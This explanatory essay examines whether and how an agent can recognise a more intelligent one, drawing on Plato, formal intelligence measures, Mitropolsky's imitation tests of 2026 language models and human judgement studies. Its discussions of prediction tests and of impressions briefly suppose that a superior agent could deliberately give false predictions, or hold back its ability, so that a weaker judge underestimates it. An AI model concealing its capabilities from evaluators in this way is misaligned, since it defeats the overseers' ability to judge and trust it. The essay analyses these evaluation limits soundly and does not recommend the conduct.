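# How an agent can recognise a more intelligent agent, and whether that agent's goals should count for more

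## The problem of judging a mind better than one's own

Recognising greater intelligence is the problem of how one agent (the judge) can tell that another (the target) is more intelligent than itself. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal or a program. A goal is a state of the world that the agent acts to bring about. Intelligence, for now, means the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations, though formal definitions differ. Plato discussed a version of the problem, in which a layman has difficulty picking out an expert. The problem has since come up in speculation about extraterrestrial life and in the study of artificial intelligence.

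An agent's goals can have two kinds of priority. Its moral weight is how much its interests or goals should count in a decision. Its strategic weight is how much its goals affect the outcome because of what it can do or withhold. A newborn has much moral weight and almost no strategic weight, while a kidnapper with a hostage has strategic weight he doesn't deserve. A judge assigning either kind of weight by intelligence would first have to recognise intelligence greater than its own, and there is an old argument that it can't.

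### The doctor and the pretender

In Plato's *Charmides*, Critias proposes that temperance, which he and Socrates take to involve knowing oneself, is a "science of science", a knowledge of knowledge itself with no other subject matter. Socrates asks whether someone with this knowledge could tell a real doctor from a quack. He would have to check whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether the treatment is right, and he could do neither without knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that the temperate man can tell doctors from quacks only if he is also a doctor, just as any craftsman can recognise only those who share his craft.

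*Charmides, or On Temperance*, in the translation by Tsouna (2022), opens with a small case of this problem. The young Charmides has been waking with a heavy head, and Critias sends him word that he is to meet a doctor. The supposed doctor is Socrates, who plays along and claims to know a remedy, a leaf that works only with a charm. Charmides knows who Socrates is, and offers to write the charm down.

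Socrates grants that if people could recognise knowledge, they would put those who had it in charge, and a household or state run that way would be free of error. But he separately doubts that this would make people happy. He imagines a city that detects every false pilot, doctor and general. Its people would be healthier, safer at sea and better shod, but the other sciences do people good only when combined with the knowledge of good and evil. So even the ability to recognise competence perfectly would not settle what the competent ought to aim at.

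Applying the example of the doctor to intelligence in general takes some care. The pretender knows no medicine, whereas someone judging a more intelligent agent has the same kind of ability, but less of it. Socrates also asks for a judgement based on knowledge of medicine, but a patient who can't follow a doctor's reasoning can still count how many of the doctor's patients get well. Much of the dispute is about how much a judge can learn from such outside evidence.

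### The argument in steps

Put in terms of intelligence, the argument runs as follows.

1. A rule that ranks goals by the intelligence of the agents that hold them needs some agent to apply it.
2. An agent less intelligent than its target cannot reliably tell that the target is more intelligent.
3. A rule that an agent cannot apply cannot guide that agent.
4. So intelligence cannot serve as the ranking that decides whose goals come first.

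A rule needs someone to apply it, almost by definition. The argument depends mostly on the claim that weaker agents cannot recognise stronger ones, which is two claims. The claim about people, animals and existing machines is empirical, since an experimenter can ask judges to assess them and count the mistakes. If the claim covers every possible agent, it becomes a mathematical one about whether any procedure could give the right answer for all programs. A proof that no such procedure exists would be weak evidence about how well a particular judge can assess a particular agent.

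The moral part of the argument, or at least the part about what rules are for, is the claim that a rule nobody can apply cannot guide action. This is easy to accept, but it proves less than it seems to, because a standard can be correct even if nobody can apply it. For example, the fair way to divide an estate may depend on what the dead man would have wanted. If he told no one, his heirs don't know which division is fair, but it doesn't follow that none is. Someone who believes that greater intelligence gives an agent's goals greater moral weight can likewise say that it does so even when nobody can tell which agent is more intelligent. So the argument, if it works, rules out using intelligence as a guide to action but doesn't show that intelligence is morally irrelevant.

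The conclusion also follows only if every judge is the less intelligent party. Recognising a less intelligent agent may be much easier than recognising a more intelligent one. In *Hackers & painters*, the programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2004) describes a programmer who works in an imaginary language, Blub. The programmer can tell that some languages are less powerful than Blub because they lack features he uses. More powerful languages just look weird to him, about equal to Blub with some complicated extras. Graham is writing about languages, and from experience rather than experiments. But if minds are like this, only the more intelligent agent could apply the ranking, and that agent is also the one that gains from the rule. The less intelligent agent would have to take its word, and could not tell whether it was a pretender.

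The argument also depends on what "reliably" means. A judge that is right four times in five can still act on a rule if it can tolerate the consequences of being wrong the fifth time. This matters most for strategy. An agent deciding whether to fight or bargain needs a rough probability that the other side can beat it, not a rule about whose goals deserve to prevail. The other side's strategic strength will also affect the outcome whether or not anyone has recognised it. The argument is therefore stronger against using intelligence to rank agents morally than against taking it into account when planning.

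### Noticing, comparing, measuring

"Recognising a more intelligent agent" covers three tasks, each harder than the last: noticing that a mind is there, telling that it is more intelligent than one's own, and telling by how much.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Recognizing Intelligence* that we can recognise the work of an intelligent agent without knowing its goal. He imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a machine of gleaming chrome, with superconducting cables and dozens of meshing gears. He has no idea what it is for, yet he feels sure that something intelligent made it. This needs explaining, because he thinks of intelligence as the ability to hit narrow targets in a large space of possibilities, and here he doesn't know the target. He explains it by pointing out that many different goals share the same subproblems. Any machine with a steady purpose has a use for parts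 that keep their shape, such as metal ones. Any machine that generates force in one place and uses it in another has a use for gears that mesh, and most random shapes would not mesh. The judge can recognise that these subproblems have been solved without knowing the final goal. This assumes that the alien's goals are orderly enough to stay the same from one moment to the next, since a mind with purely random goals would produce nothing the judge could recognise.

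Readers who replied to Yudkowsky thought that his test counted too many things as signs of a mind. One pointed out that evolution has no mind, yet it has produced meshing gears and electrical conductors. Others held that the judge really relies on knowing what nature makes unaided. One gave the example of a salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron. The shape can be described in a few sentences, but it would still reveal a mind's involvement because salt grows in cubes. That objection seems right, and it implies that noticing a mind depends mainly on how well the judge knows the surroundings, and less on the judge's own intelligence. Stephen Wolfram, on Wolfram Science, is more pessimistic. He thinks that sophisticated computation is not hard to find, and that people see intelligence only where its details happen to resemble those of their own.

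A superior mind might also have trouble recognising a less intelligent one. *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists it is unable to recognize humans* explores the assumption that such a mind neither understands human intelligence nor notices that it exists, much as people do not credit fish with an intelligence like their own. This is only an assumption, but it is a reason to be cautious about the idea that a more intelligent agent can easily judge a less intelligent one.

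To recognise that a target is more intelligent than itself, a judge must estimate both the target's level and its own. Even if it is right about the target, it can miss a superior by overrating itself, or see one where there is none by underrating itself. Plato's temperate man was supposed to have this self-knowledge, but Socrates could not find where he would get it. Socrates argued that a man knows health through medicine and building through the builder's art, and that knowledge of knowledge alone adds nothing to either.

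A judge can compare another agent with itself without measuring its own intelligence. A post from the Poggio Lab at MIT describes a test in which agent B converses with a partner that is equally likely to be agent A or another copy of B, and B has to say which. If B is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is some small margin, then A ranks at or above B. Presumably this is because anything that can pass for B has at least B's abilities. The author admits to not knowing how large ε should be. A larger problem is that the result shows little about whether A is superior, since an equal would also pass and a far more intelligent agent that made no effort to sound like B would fail.

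It is even harder to judge how much more intelligent another agent is. In *The Level Above Mine*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky offers as a general rule that one cannot discriminate between levels too far above one's own. His evidence is an anecdote in which someone told him, in earnest, that he was really bright and ought to go to college. He suggests that levels may start to blur beyond about one standard deviation above the judge, but calls this figure a wild guess. (On a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average is ahead of roughly 84% of people.) The anecdote supports the central argument less than it first seems to, because a judge who can't tell the higher levels apart may still see correctly that they are higher, as the person who recommended college did. Graham's programmer has a more basic problem, since he doesn't notice that what he is looking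 at is above his own level.

Which of these failures matters depends on the rule for weighing the agents' goals. If the more intelligent of two agents is to prevail, and the judge is one of them, the judge only needs to tell whether the other is more intelligent than itself. But a judge that has to choose between two agents more intelligent than itself, or weight goals in proportion to intelligence, also needs to distinguish between levels of intelligence above its own.

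*Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines whether one learner can evaluate another without working through the other's whole environment and its responses to it from scratch. According to its title, an efficient test requires the two to be cognitively close. Closeness differs from rank, since two minds can be far apart without either being more intelligent.

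### A ranking with gaps

Talk of levels of intelligence assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, traces this assumption to cases like a parent and a child, where it seems obvious that the more intelligent party knows everything the other knows and more. He calls this a delusion. He describes a mind as a bundle of specialised programs, each for a domain such as spatial relations, emotional expressions or contagion. His iron law is that a program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. Adding programs reduces the range of things a mind is stupid about but never eliminates it. Tooby also inferred that general intelligence would not simply appear once there was enough computing hardware, a forecast that the breadth of later language models has made much harder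 to defend. The point about ranking doesn't depend on that forecast, only on the observation that the lesser of two minds often knows something the greater doesn't, or can do something it can't.

One agent can be said to rank above another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, meaning that it can leave some pairs unranked. In an invented example with two tasks, agent A scores 9 and 7, B scores 6 and 4, and C scores 5 and 8. A ranks above B, but C ranks neither above nor below either of them, because it does worse than both on the first task and better than both on the second.

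A weighted sum of the task scores ranks all three agents, but the order depends on the weights. With equal weights it is A, C, B. C comes first if the second task gets more than four-fifths of the weight, and last if the first task does. Only A's lead over B holds under all weightings. Clear rankings also quickly become rarer as the number of tasks grows. If scores on different tasks were independent, the chance that one of two random agents beats the other on all *n* tasks would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is one half for two tasks and 1 in 512 for ten. Clear rankings are more common than that when abilities are correlated, as they are to some degree in people.

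Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that such correlations carry over from one kind of mind to another. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and any way of listing or weighting them is arbitrary. If one model for measuring intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another about as plausible will give it a very different score. They suggest that a dolphin that judged people by how they manage in the sea would be as unfair as a person who puts a server in the desert with no power and concludes that the language model on it is stupid.

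One mind may still be better than another on every dimension. Yudkowsky, comparing himself with the mathematician John Conway, considers that Conway's brain may just be specialised in a different direction, and then that he himself may be "dominated by him along all dimensions". If the second is true, Conway ranks higher however the dimensions are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths over machines for as long as the two are built differently, but this is a prediction. Strategic weight should be judged on the abilities that decide a particular conflict. These may be few, so one side can be clearly better at all of them even if the ranking over all possible tasks is incomplete.

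The judge may not be able to write out the long list of tasks anyway. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that another intelligence organises its knowledge using different distinctions from the ones humans use. A human judge could then be unable to name the tasks on which the target is ahead, and would tend to give weight to the tasks they can name, which are likely to be the ones humans are good at.

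Intelligence ranks agents only partially, which is a second reason to doubt that it can settle whose goals come first. This reason doesn't depend on the disputed claim that weaker minds cannot recognise stronger ones. When each agent is better at some things, a rule that favours the more intelligent agent gives no answer until somebody decides how much each ability counts, even if the judge has overlooked nothing. When one agent is better at everything, the rule gives an answer, but the weaker agent still has to find out that the other is better at everything.

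## What "more intelligent than" can mean

One well-known definition of intelligence gives a weight to every possible task, using a formula that tries to settle how much each ability counts. Other definitions use no weights and compare agents by how unlikely their achievements are, by which agent can predict the other, or by which can pass for the other. Each definition requires the judge to know something different, and a judge less intelligent than the agent being judged will often not know it.

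### A score over all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines a single number for an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent interacts with each environment in turns. It acts, then receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The measure includes every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its rewards never add up to more than 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight, and the measure gives simpler environments more weight.

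They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a high one, because no program much shorter than the full list would reproduce them. The score of an agent π is then

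Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment in bits, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight.

The formula gives low scores to specialists. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a crude learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought. The learner takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Deep Blue does extremely well at chess but is useless elsewhere, and chess is one fairly complicated environment with little weight in the formula. The crude learner learns something in almost every environment, so Legg and Hutter conclude, without calculating either score, that it scores higher.

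Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Since 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test, they think a measure of intelligence should also reward agents for using the razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

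A more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter's formula needs a "reference machine", which amounts to a choice of language, and that choice can change how agents rank. Suppose two agents are compared in two environments, a maze and a card game. On one machine the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game takes 5, but on another machine these lengths are swapped.

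| Agent | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Score (maze 3 bits, card game 5) | Score (maze 5 bits, card game 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.109 |

A ranks higher on one machine and B on the other, though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter describe Kolmogorov complexity as nearly independent of the reference machine. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other with a program of fixed length, so changing machines adds at most that length to any description. This hardly matters for very long descriptions, but the score uses the length as an exponent, so a shift of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. A shift of 2 bits was enough to reverse the order in the example.

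Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They used AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score and that no real computer could run. They constructed an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight. On that machine AIXI's score is as close to zero as one likes, and an agent that starts with any other action scores nearly 1. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which its score is almost the highest possible. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

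Leike and Hutter themselves call these rigged machines unnatural. A sensible programming language would not have a specially short program for the environment that ruins AIXI. But nobody has managed to define a natural machine. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller looked for a stable probability distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines close to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

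Judges could still agree on a reference machine by convention, much as people agreed on the length of a metre, and the ranking would then be definite. But if the ranking determines whose goals come first, every agent has a reason to argue for the machine that favours it, and the formula gives no way to choose between the machines.

The partial order, which needs no weights, doesn't help either. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent ranks above another in this order when it covers all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently in a way that affects their rewards, one can build an environment that leads them to that point and then rewards only what the supposedly lesser agent does. So anyone who says that one mind is better than another "on every dimension" must have a shorter list of dimensions in mind. Someone has to choose that list, and the choice can be reasonable because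 nobody meets most of these environments.

Even with an agreed machine, the judge could not work out the score, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that the score is computable only asymptotically, so turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. A lead on a few environments also does not guarantee a lead overall. The weights of all environments can add up to as much as 1, and the maze and the card game together have a weight of about 0.16. If the other environments had most of the remaining weight, they could easily reverse A's lead of 0.056.

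### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* takes a different approach, which looks at what an agent has brought about. The judge lists the possible outcomes, counts those that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got, and calculates

optimisation power = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

in bits. An agent that gets the best of 1,024 outcomes has exerted 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the case of an agent that gets the second best of eight. Two outcomes are at least as good as that one, so the agent has exerted log₂(8 ÷ 2) = 2 bits.

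"Good" here means good by the agent's own preferences, so the judge has to know them. It can't assume whatever preferences fit the result, because every outcome is the best one for some goal. For example, a man who trips and falls into a hedge has achieved 10 bits if he wanted to land in exactly that spot, out of 1,024 where he might have landed.

Yudkowsky's imagined alien machine suggests a partial way round this, since the judge can guess that its maker wanted the gears to mesh. If one in a million random pairs of shapes would mesh, the gears alone are evidence of about 20 bits. This figure is a minimum, and a less intelligent judge will probably set it too low, because it can only give credit for solving problems it recognises. For example, the machine also had superconducting cables. An engineer from before the discovery of superconductivity would have seen ordinary cables and missed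 a large part of the achievement.

The number of bits also depends on how finely the judge divides up the outcomes. If the judge splits the six worst of eight outcomes into 62 variants, the second-best result goes from 2 out of 8, or 2 bits, to 2 out of 64, or 5 bits, although the agent did nothing different. A single outcome may also be due to luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one ten-dollar note after another and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note after each yes. At the thirteenth note, he will shoot anyone who says yes. A sensible player has noticed the pattern by then, says yes and dies, while someone not intelligent enough to notice it may say no and survive.

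A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one domain. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means that the agent must do well in many domains and achieve a lot with the resources it has. To apply this definition, the judge must also know the target's resources. Correcting for resources may be a mistake when assessing strategic weight. A rich and rather stupid opponent can be as hard to stop as a poor and brilliant one, because what matters to a planner is what the opponent can achieve, whether by intelligence or by money.

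### Who can predict whom

A judge that doesn't know what the target wants can still try to predict what it will do next. The LessWrong post *more on predicting agents* suggests using prediction to compare intelligence. In the simplest version, A ranks above B if A can predict B but B cannot predict A.

The post illustrates this with polynomials, which are formulas built from powers of a variable. The highest power is the degree, so a straight line has degree 1 and *x*² has degree 2. Suppose an agent acts according to a polynomial of degree *k*, and a predictor can represent polynomials only up to degree *j*. If *j* is larger than *k*, the predictor can in principle be right every time, but if *j* is smaller, it will usually go wrong somewhere. For example, if the agent's actions are the square numbers, a predictor limited to straight lines sees 1 and 4 and expects 7, but the agent plays 9.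 A predictor that can use squares sees 1, 4 and 9 and correctly expects 16. The post adds that speed also matters, since a correct prediction is useless if it comes too late, and that an agent that can predict its opponent without being predictable itself may have a decisive strategic advantage.

One advantage of this test is that a weaker judge can count its own wrong predictions without knowing the target's goals. But things can be unpredictable for reasons other than intelligence. A commenter pointed out that, by this test, nothing could be smarter than a true random number generator, because nobody can predict one. The objection works if unpredictability is the whole test. If the smarter agent must also be able to predict the other, the generator falls outside the ranking, because it predicts nothing and nothing predicts it. Intelligent agents sometimes put themselves outside the ranking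 on purpose by acting randomly. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a good player is to choose at random, so two good players will be equally unable to predict each other.

A judge can tell a superior agent from a random one by whether it can predict the agent's results, even when it can't predict the agent's moves. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a neighbourhood he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next corner, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. With a random driver he could predict neither. If a judge keeps failing to predict the target's moves but keeps correctly predicting that the target will succeed, it has fairly good evidence that the target knows something it doesn't. But the judge can only predict success if it knows what the target is trying to do, which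 brings back the problem of knowing the target's goals.

The other half of the comparison, whether A can predict B, is harder for B to check. A could write down its predictions and seal them until B has acted. This works only if A cooperates, and if A wants B to underestimate it, A can deliberately write down wrong predictions.

An agent that can predict another also doesn't necessarily act better than it. Another commenter gave the example of Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each knows the other's preference and can predict the other perfectly, but thinks the other is making a mistake. Only testing both strategies would show who is right, and a single test could mislead.

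Agents can also be compared by how well they predict the same data, instead of each other. Hector Zenil of King's College London, interviewed in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), has devised a test of how well language models compress and continue sequences. The models did worse as the sequences became more complex, and some newer models scored below older ones. Zenil thinks developers had optimised the newer models for tests based on human abilities. Yet the same article reports that an amateur had recently used ChatGPT to solve a mathematical problem that had been open for 60 years. An agent that is poor at continuing sequences may be very good at mathematics, so a judge using Zenil's test still has to decide how much skill with sequences should count towards intelligence.

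### Who can pass for whom

In *What is Intelligence?*, Mitropolsky (2026) proposes ordering agents by the Poggio Lab's conversation test, in which A poses as B and B tries to tell A from another B. A passes, written A ≥ B, if B is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε. A ranks strictly above B if A ≥ B but not B ≥ A.

The judge doesn't have to know A's goals or choose any tasks, since B makes up the questions as it goes along. But B gives its guess at the end of each conversation, and only a referee who knows who the partner was can say whether the guess was right. When A is good enough to pass, B's conversations with A look to B just like its conversations with copies of itself, so B must trust the referee completely. A dishonest referee could connect B to copies of itself every time and report that B was right half the time. B could not tell this referee from an honest one, just as the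 person in Plato's example who knows no medicine cannot tell a pretender from a real doctor.

The referee also needs many conversations. If ε is 0.05, the result depends on whether B is right 50% or 55% of the time. Telling these apart takes about 780 conversations, if the referee accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none and a 20% chance of missing a real one. Telling 50% from 51% takes nearly 20,000 at the same error rates.

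To rank agents from such pairwise results, one would like the relation to be transitive, meaning that A ≥ B and B ≥ C imply A ≥ C. The obvious argument for transitivity, that A can imitate C because A can do whatever B can do and B can imitate C, has two gaps. First, A has only shown that it can do what B thought of asking for, and B may never have asked it to imitate C. Second, A has only fooled B, and C might notice things that B misses.

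Mitropolsky's proof uses assumptions to close the gaps. It covers only agents that sometimes ask their partner to imitate C when judging, and that respond to such a request in the same way whatever came before it. The judge may also consult a fresh copy of itself. When B asks its partner to imitate C, A's imitation must look to B like B's own imitation of C, or B would catch A. If C could tell the two imitations apart, B could too, by asking its fresh copy to play C and read the transcripts. So C can't tell them apart, and since B's imitation already fools C, A's does as well. Mitropolsky admits that the proof also assumes agents actually do the clever things they could do.

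The promised follow-up, *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, May 2026), proves a more exact theorem. If A passes against B with margin α, and B against C with margin β, then A passes against C with margin α/ζ + β + γ + δ. ζ is how often B thinks of asking for an imitation of C, and γ and δ measure how far the agents fall short of two further assumptions. Dividing by ζ makes the guarantee weak when B rarely asks. If B asks one time in ten, a margin of 0.01 between A and B adds 0.1 to the margin between A and C. Mitropolsky and colleagues do not claim that present language models satisfy the assumptions.

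They also ran the test on nine language models available in late April 2026, in 2,160 conversations. With ε at 0, the relation was just under 60% transitive. Some of the failures may be due to chance, because each comparison between two models used only 50 to 80 conversations, which leaves an uncertainty of more than ten percentage points either way. Ranking the models by their average success as imitator and judge gave roughly the same order as established benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked highest, and the small models Qwen3 32B and Ministral 8B ranked lowest.

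The individual comparisons look much stranger than the averages. GPT-5.4 nearly always said that the other agent was not GPT-5.4. It recognised a copy of itself in only 7 of 39 conversations, and correctly rejected Gemini in 36 of 38 and Claude Opus in 39 of 40. Its overall accuracy was therefore about 56% against Gemini and 58% against Claude. With ε at 0.1, both would rank at or above GPT-5.4, even though it almost always said correctly that they were different models. A judge that always gave the same answer would be right exactly half the time, so any agent would rank at or above it, even one that sent only blank messages.

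The ranking also depends on ε. GPT-5.4 fooled Claude Opus in all 40 of its attempts. It ranks strictly above Claude Opus when ε is 0, but the two rank equally when ε is 0.1.

Recognition also depends heavily on how a model writes. Mitropolsky and colleagues found questions about style, identity or similar signs in 88.5% of the conversations they could classify, and questions of substance, such as mathematics or coding, in 62.6%. In a further experiment, they told the judges to ignore style and identity. Claude Opus's success at unmasking Qwen fell from 24 of 25 conversations to 7 of 25, and its success against Gemini fell from 22 of 40 to 1 of 25. Telling it to ask harder questions partly restored its success. Claude seems to have often recognised its imitators by how they wrote rather than by what they couldn't do.

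An agent can also fail because it is unfamiliar with the agent it is imitating. If every B knows a password and asks its partner for it, an A that has never met a B will fail, however intelligent it is. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore tried a version in which A first talks to a B. This helped Gemini imitate Claude almost perfectly, but some other models got worse, apparently because they exaggerated what they had seen.

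Some smaller experiments are relevant to what a weak judge can see. When Claude judged Gemini's imitation of it, its accuracy rose from 40% after one exchange to 90% after three or more. Ministral, judging the same imitator, did not become more accurate with extra exchanges. In another version, a third model judged whether A could pass for B. As the judge, Claude could still rank the models with ε as high as 0.3, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen could not rank them at any ε above 0. The samples were small, with ten conversations for each combination in the second version. The results fit the old argument that a weaker mind sees less of the difference, but they also fit the simpler explanation that some models are bad at this particular game.

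An earlier version of *The Generalized Turing Test*, by Mitropolsky, Hong and colleagues, presented the comparison as a notion of relative intelligence that depends on no task or dataset. The later version is more cautious and acknowledges that agreement with benchmarks does not establish that the test measures general intelligence. That caution seems right, because the test measures how well one agent can pass for another. Passing takes ability, but it also requires acquaintance with the other agent and a judge that knows what it is itself like.

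### Likeness to ourselves

Wolfram would expect any comparison of intelligence to come down to likeness. His *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* relies on what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. He is willing to call the weather an alien intelligence, and he imagines a spacecraft sending a probe into a swirling storm on another planet. The storm changes slightly, the craft responds, and a kind of conversation begins. He answers the objection that this is only physics by saying that what happens on Earth is only physics too, and that the storm's computations are as sophisticated as those of a human brain.

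If Wolfram is right, systems can't be ranked by sophistication, because nearly all of them are equally sophisticated. They differ in how far they are from the human way of thinking. In *A New Kind of Science*, he compares this to looking at a splash of paint: it is almost impossible to know whether somebody meant it as art without knowing the culture it came from. Zenil makes a similar complaint about tests of machines, saying that people mostly see only their own kind of intelligence. He gives the example of insects, which look more intelligent the more researchers study them.

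The principle is a conjecture that Wolfram supports with many examples of simple programs that behave in complicated ways. Even if it is true, it concerns what a system could compute if someone set it up suitably and gave it enough time. Intelligence in the sense of achieving goals depends on what a system actually computes, how fast, and for what purpose. Two computers can be equivalent in Wolfram's sense while the chess program on one beats the program on the other in every game. The principle therefore doesn't show that comparisons of intelligence are meaningless, but it does give a judge a reason to distrust its first impression, because a target that thinks in an unfamiliar way may look like noise. If a system has no goals, as is presumably true of a storm, the question of how much its goals should count does not arise, however much it computes.

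## Judging by impression, conversation and reputation

People usually judge each other's intelligence without defining it, from a conversation, a piece of work or what others say. Psychologists can check these judgements against standardised intelligence tests, though the tests have faults too. The average score is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Many of the judges in this research were students, and those being judged were all people except for some cartoon mice. The results therefore cover a small part of the range of minds that a judge might meet.

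### A minute of video

*Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment by Christoph Heine, Johannes Zimmermann, Daniel Leising and Michael Dufner. They showed 198 viewers 50 one-minute videos of people doing tasks such as reading a weather report aloud or explaining the word "symmetry". The viewers rated each person's intelligence from 1 to 5. The researchers had already given the people in the videos three tests, and they gave the viewers the same ones.

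More intelligent viewers gave more accurate ratings, as did viewers who were better at perceiving emotions or more satisfied with their lives. Good judges relied on how clearly people spoke, what they said and the vocabulary they used. Being female, empathetic or curious about other people made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to.

The more intelligent viewers were only slightly more accurate. RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a forum post about the experiment, puts the correlation between a viewer's intelligence and accuracy at about 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, about 57% of viewers with above-average intelligence would judge with above-average accuracy, compared with 43% of the rest. With 198 viewers, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.07 to 0.34. It may also be higher in the general population,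 because 72% of the viewers were university students, who probably vary less in intelligence.

A correlation of this size is far from enough to show that less able people cannot see superior ability. It doesn't refute the claim either, because it is based on each viewer's accuracy across all 50 people together. A viewer who perfectly ranked the people below their own level but confused those above it could get the same accuracy score as one who made moderate mistakes throughout. A direct test would have to compare each viewer's mistakes about people above their own level with their mistakes about people below it.

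People can also manipulate the impression they give. *Charmides* raises the problem of a quack who passes for a doctor, and *Appearing smart* (2007) reports an experiment in which some people tried to appear intelligent. Strangers who watched them on video thought they were more intelligent than a control group, but the people they were talking to did not. Looking at the other person while speaking helped. People with higher IQs did this more, but people trying to impress could also do it on purpose.

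Surprisingly, the judges estimated IQ more accurately for people who were trying to impress. Perhaps people who try to seem clever show more of their ability, and more able people have more to show. This is reassuring about targets that exaggerate their intelligence, but the result doesn't cover targets that want to seem less intelligent than they are. Their task is easier because they only have to hold back some of their ability.

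### Marking a better paper

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, came closer to testing the old argument. They proposed that doing something well often takes the same skills as judging whether someone else has done it well. For example, a person who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and won't notice when others do.

In one study, 84 students at Cornell University took a grammar test with 20 questions. The 17 students in the bottom quarter got 9.2 questions right on average but thought they had got 12.9. They also thought they had done better than 61% of the class, when they had done better than about 10%.

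Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning brought back these 17 students and the 19 in the top quarter, and gave each five other students' tests to mark. The five tests had the same average and spread as the whole class's tests, and the markers knew this. The marks the weak students gave were wrong by about 3.5 questions per test, and those the strong students gave by about 1.8. The correlation between marks and true scores was 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones.

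An extreme case shows how a marker can fail to recognise superior ability. Suppose a student gets 9 out of 20 questions right, is sure of all 20, and uses his answers to mark other tests. He will give 9 out of 20 to a perfect paper and full marks to a paper with exactly his own mistakes. Better students lose a mark on every question that they got right and he got wrong. The real students were less extreme, since a correlation of 0.37 means that they still tended to give better papers higher marks.

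But seeing the other papers did not make the weak students think less of their own. Their average estimate of their test's rank rose from the 61st percentile to the 65th (someone at the 65th percentile is ahead of 65% of the group). Their estimate of their general ability in grammar fell from the 67th to the 63rd. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The strong students raised their estimate of their test's rank from the 70th percentile to the 80th, but its actual rank was the 89th. They had known roughly how many questions they got right but wrongly assumed that everyone else did about as well.

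This supports the claim that weaker judges see less of a superior's ability, but not that they see none of it. The evidence is limited to 36 students and one grammar test. Kruger and Dunning quote the psychologist Richard Nisbett's joke about his colleague Amos Tversky, that the sooner you realised Tversky was smarter than you, the smarter you must be. This is consistent with slower people also realising it eventually.

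In another experiment they taught some of the weak students the skill they lacked. They gave 140 students ten problems, each with four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". The students had to pick the cards that could break the rule, which in this example are A and 4. The bottom quarter solved 0.3 of the ten problems on average and thought they had solved 5.5. Half the students then took a short lesson in this kind of logic, and everyone went back over their own answers. Weak students who had taken the lesson correctly identified 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for weak students who had not taken it. The lesson also helped weak students recognise how limited their ability had been.

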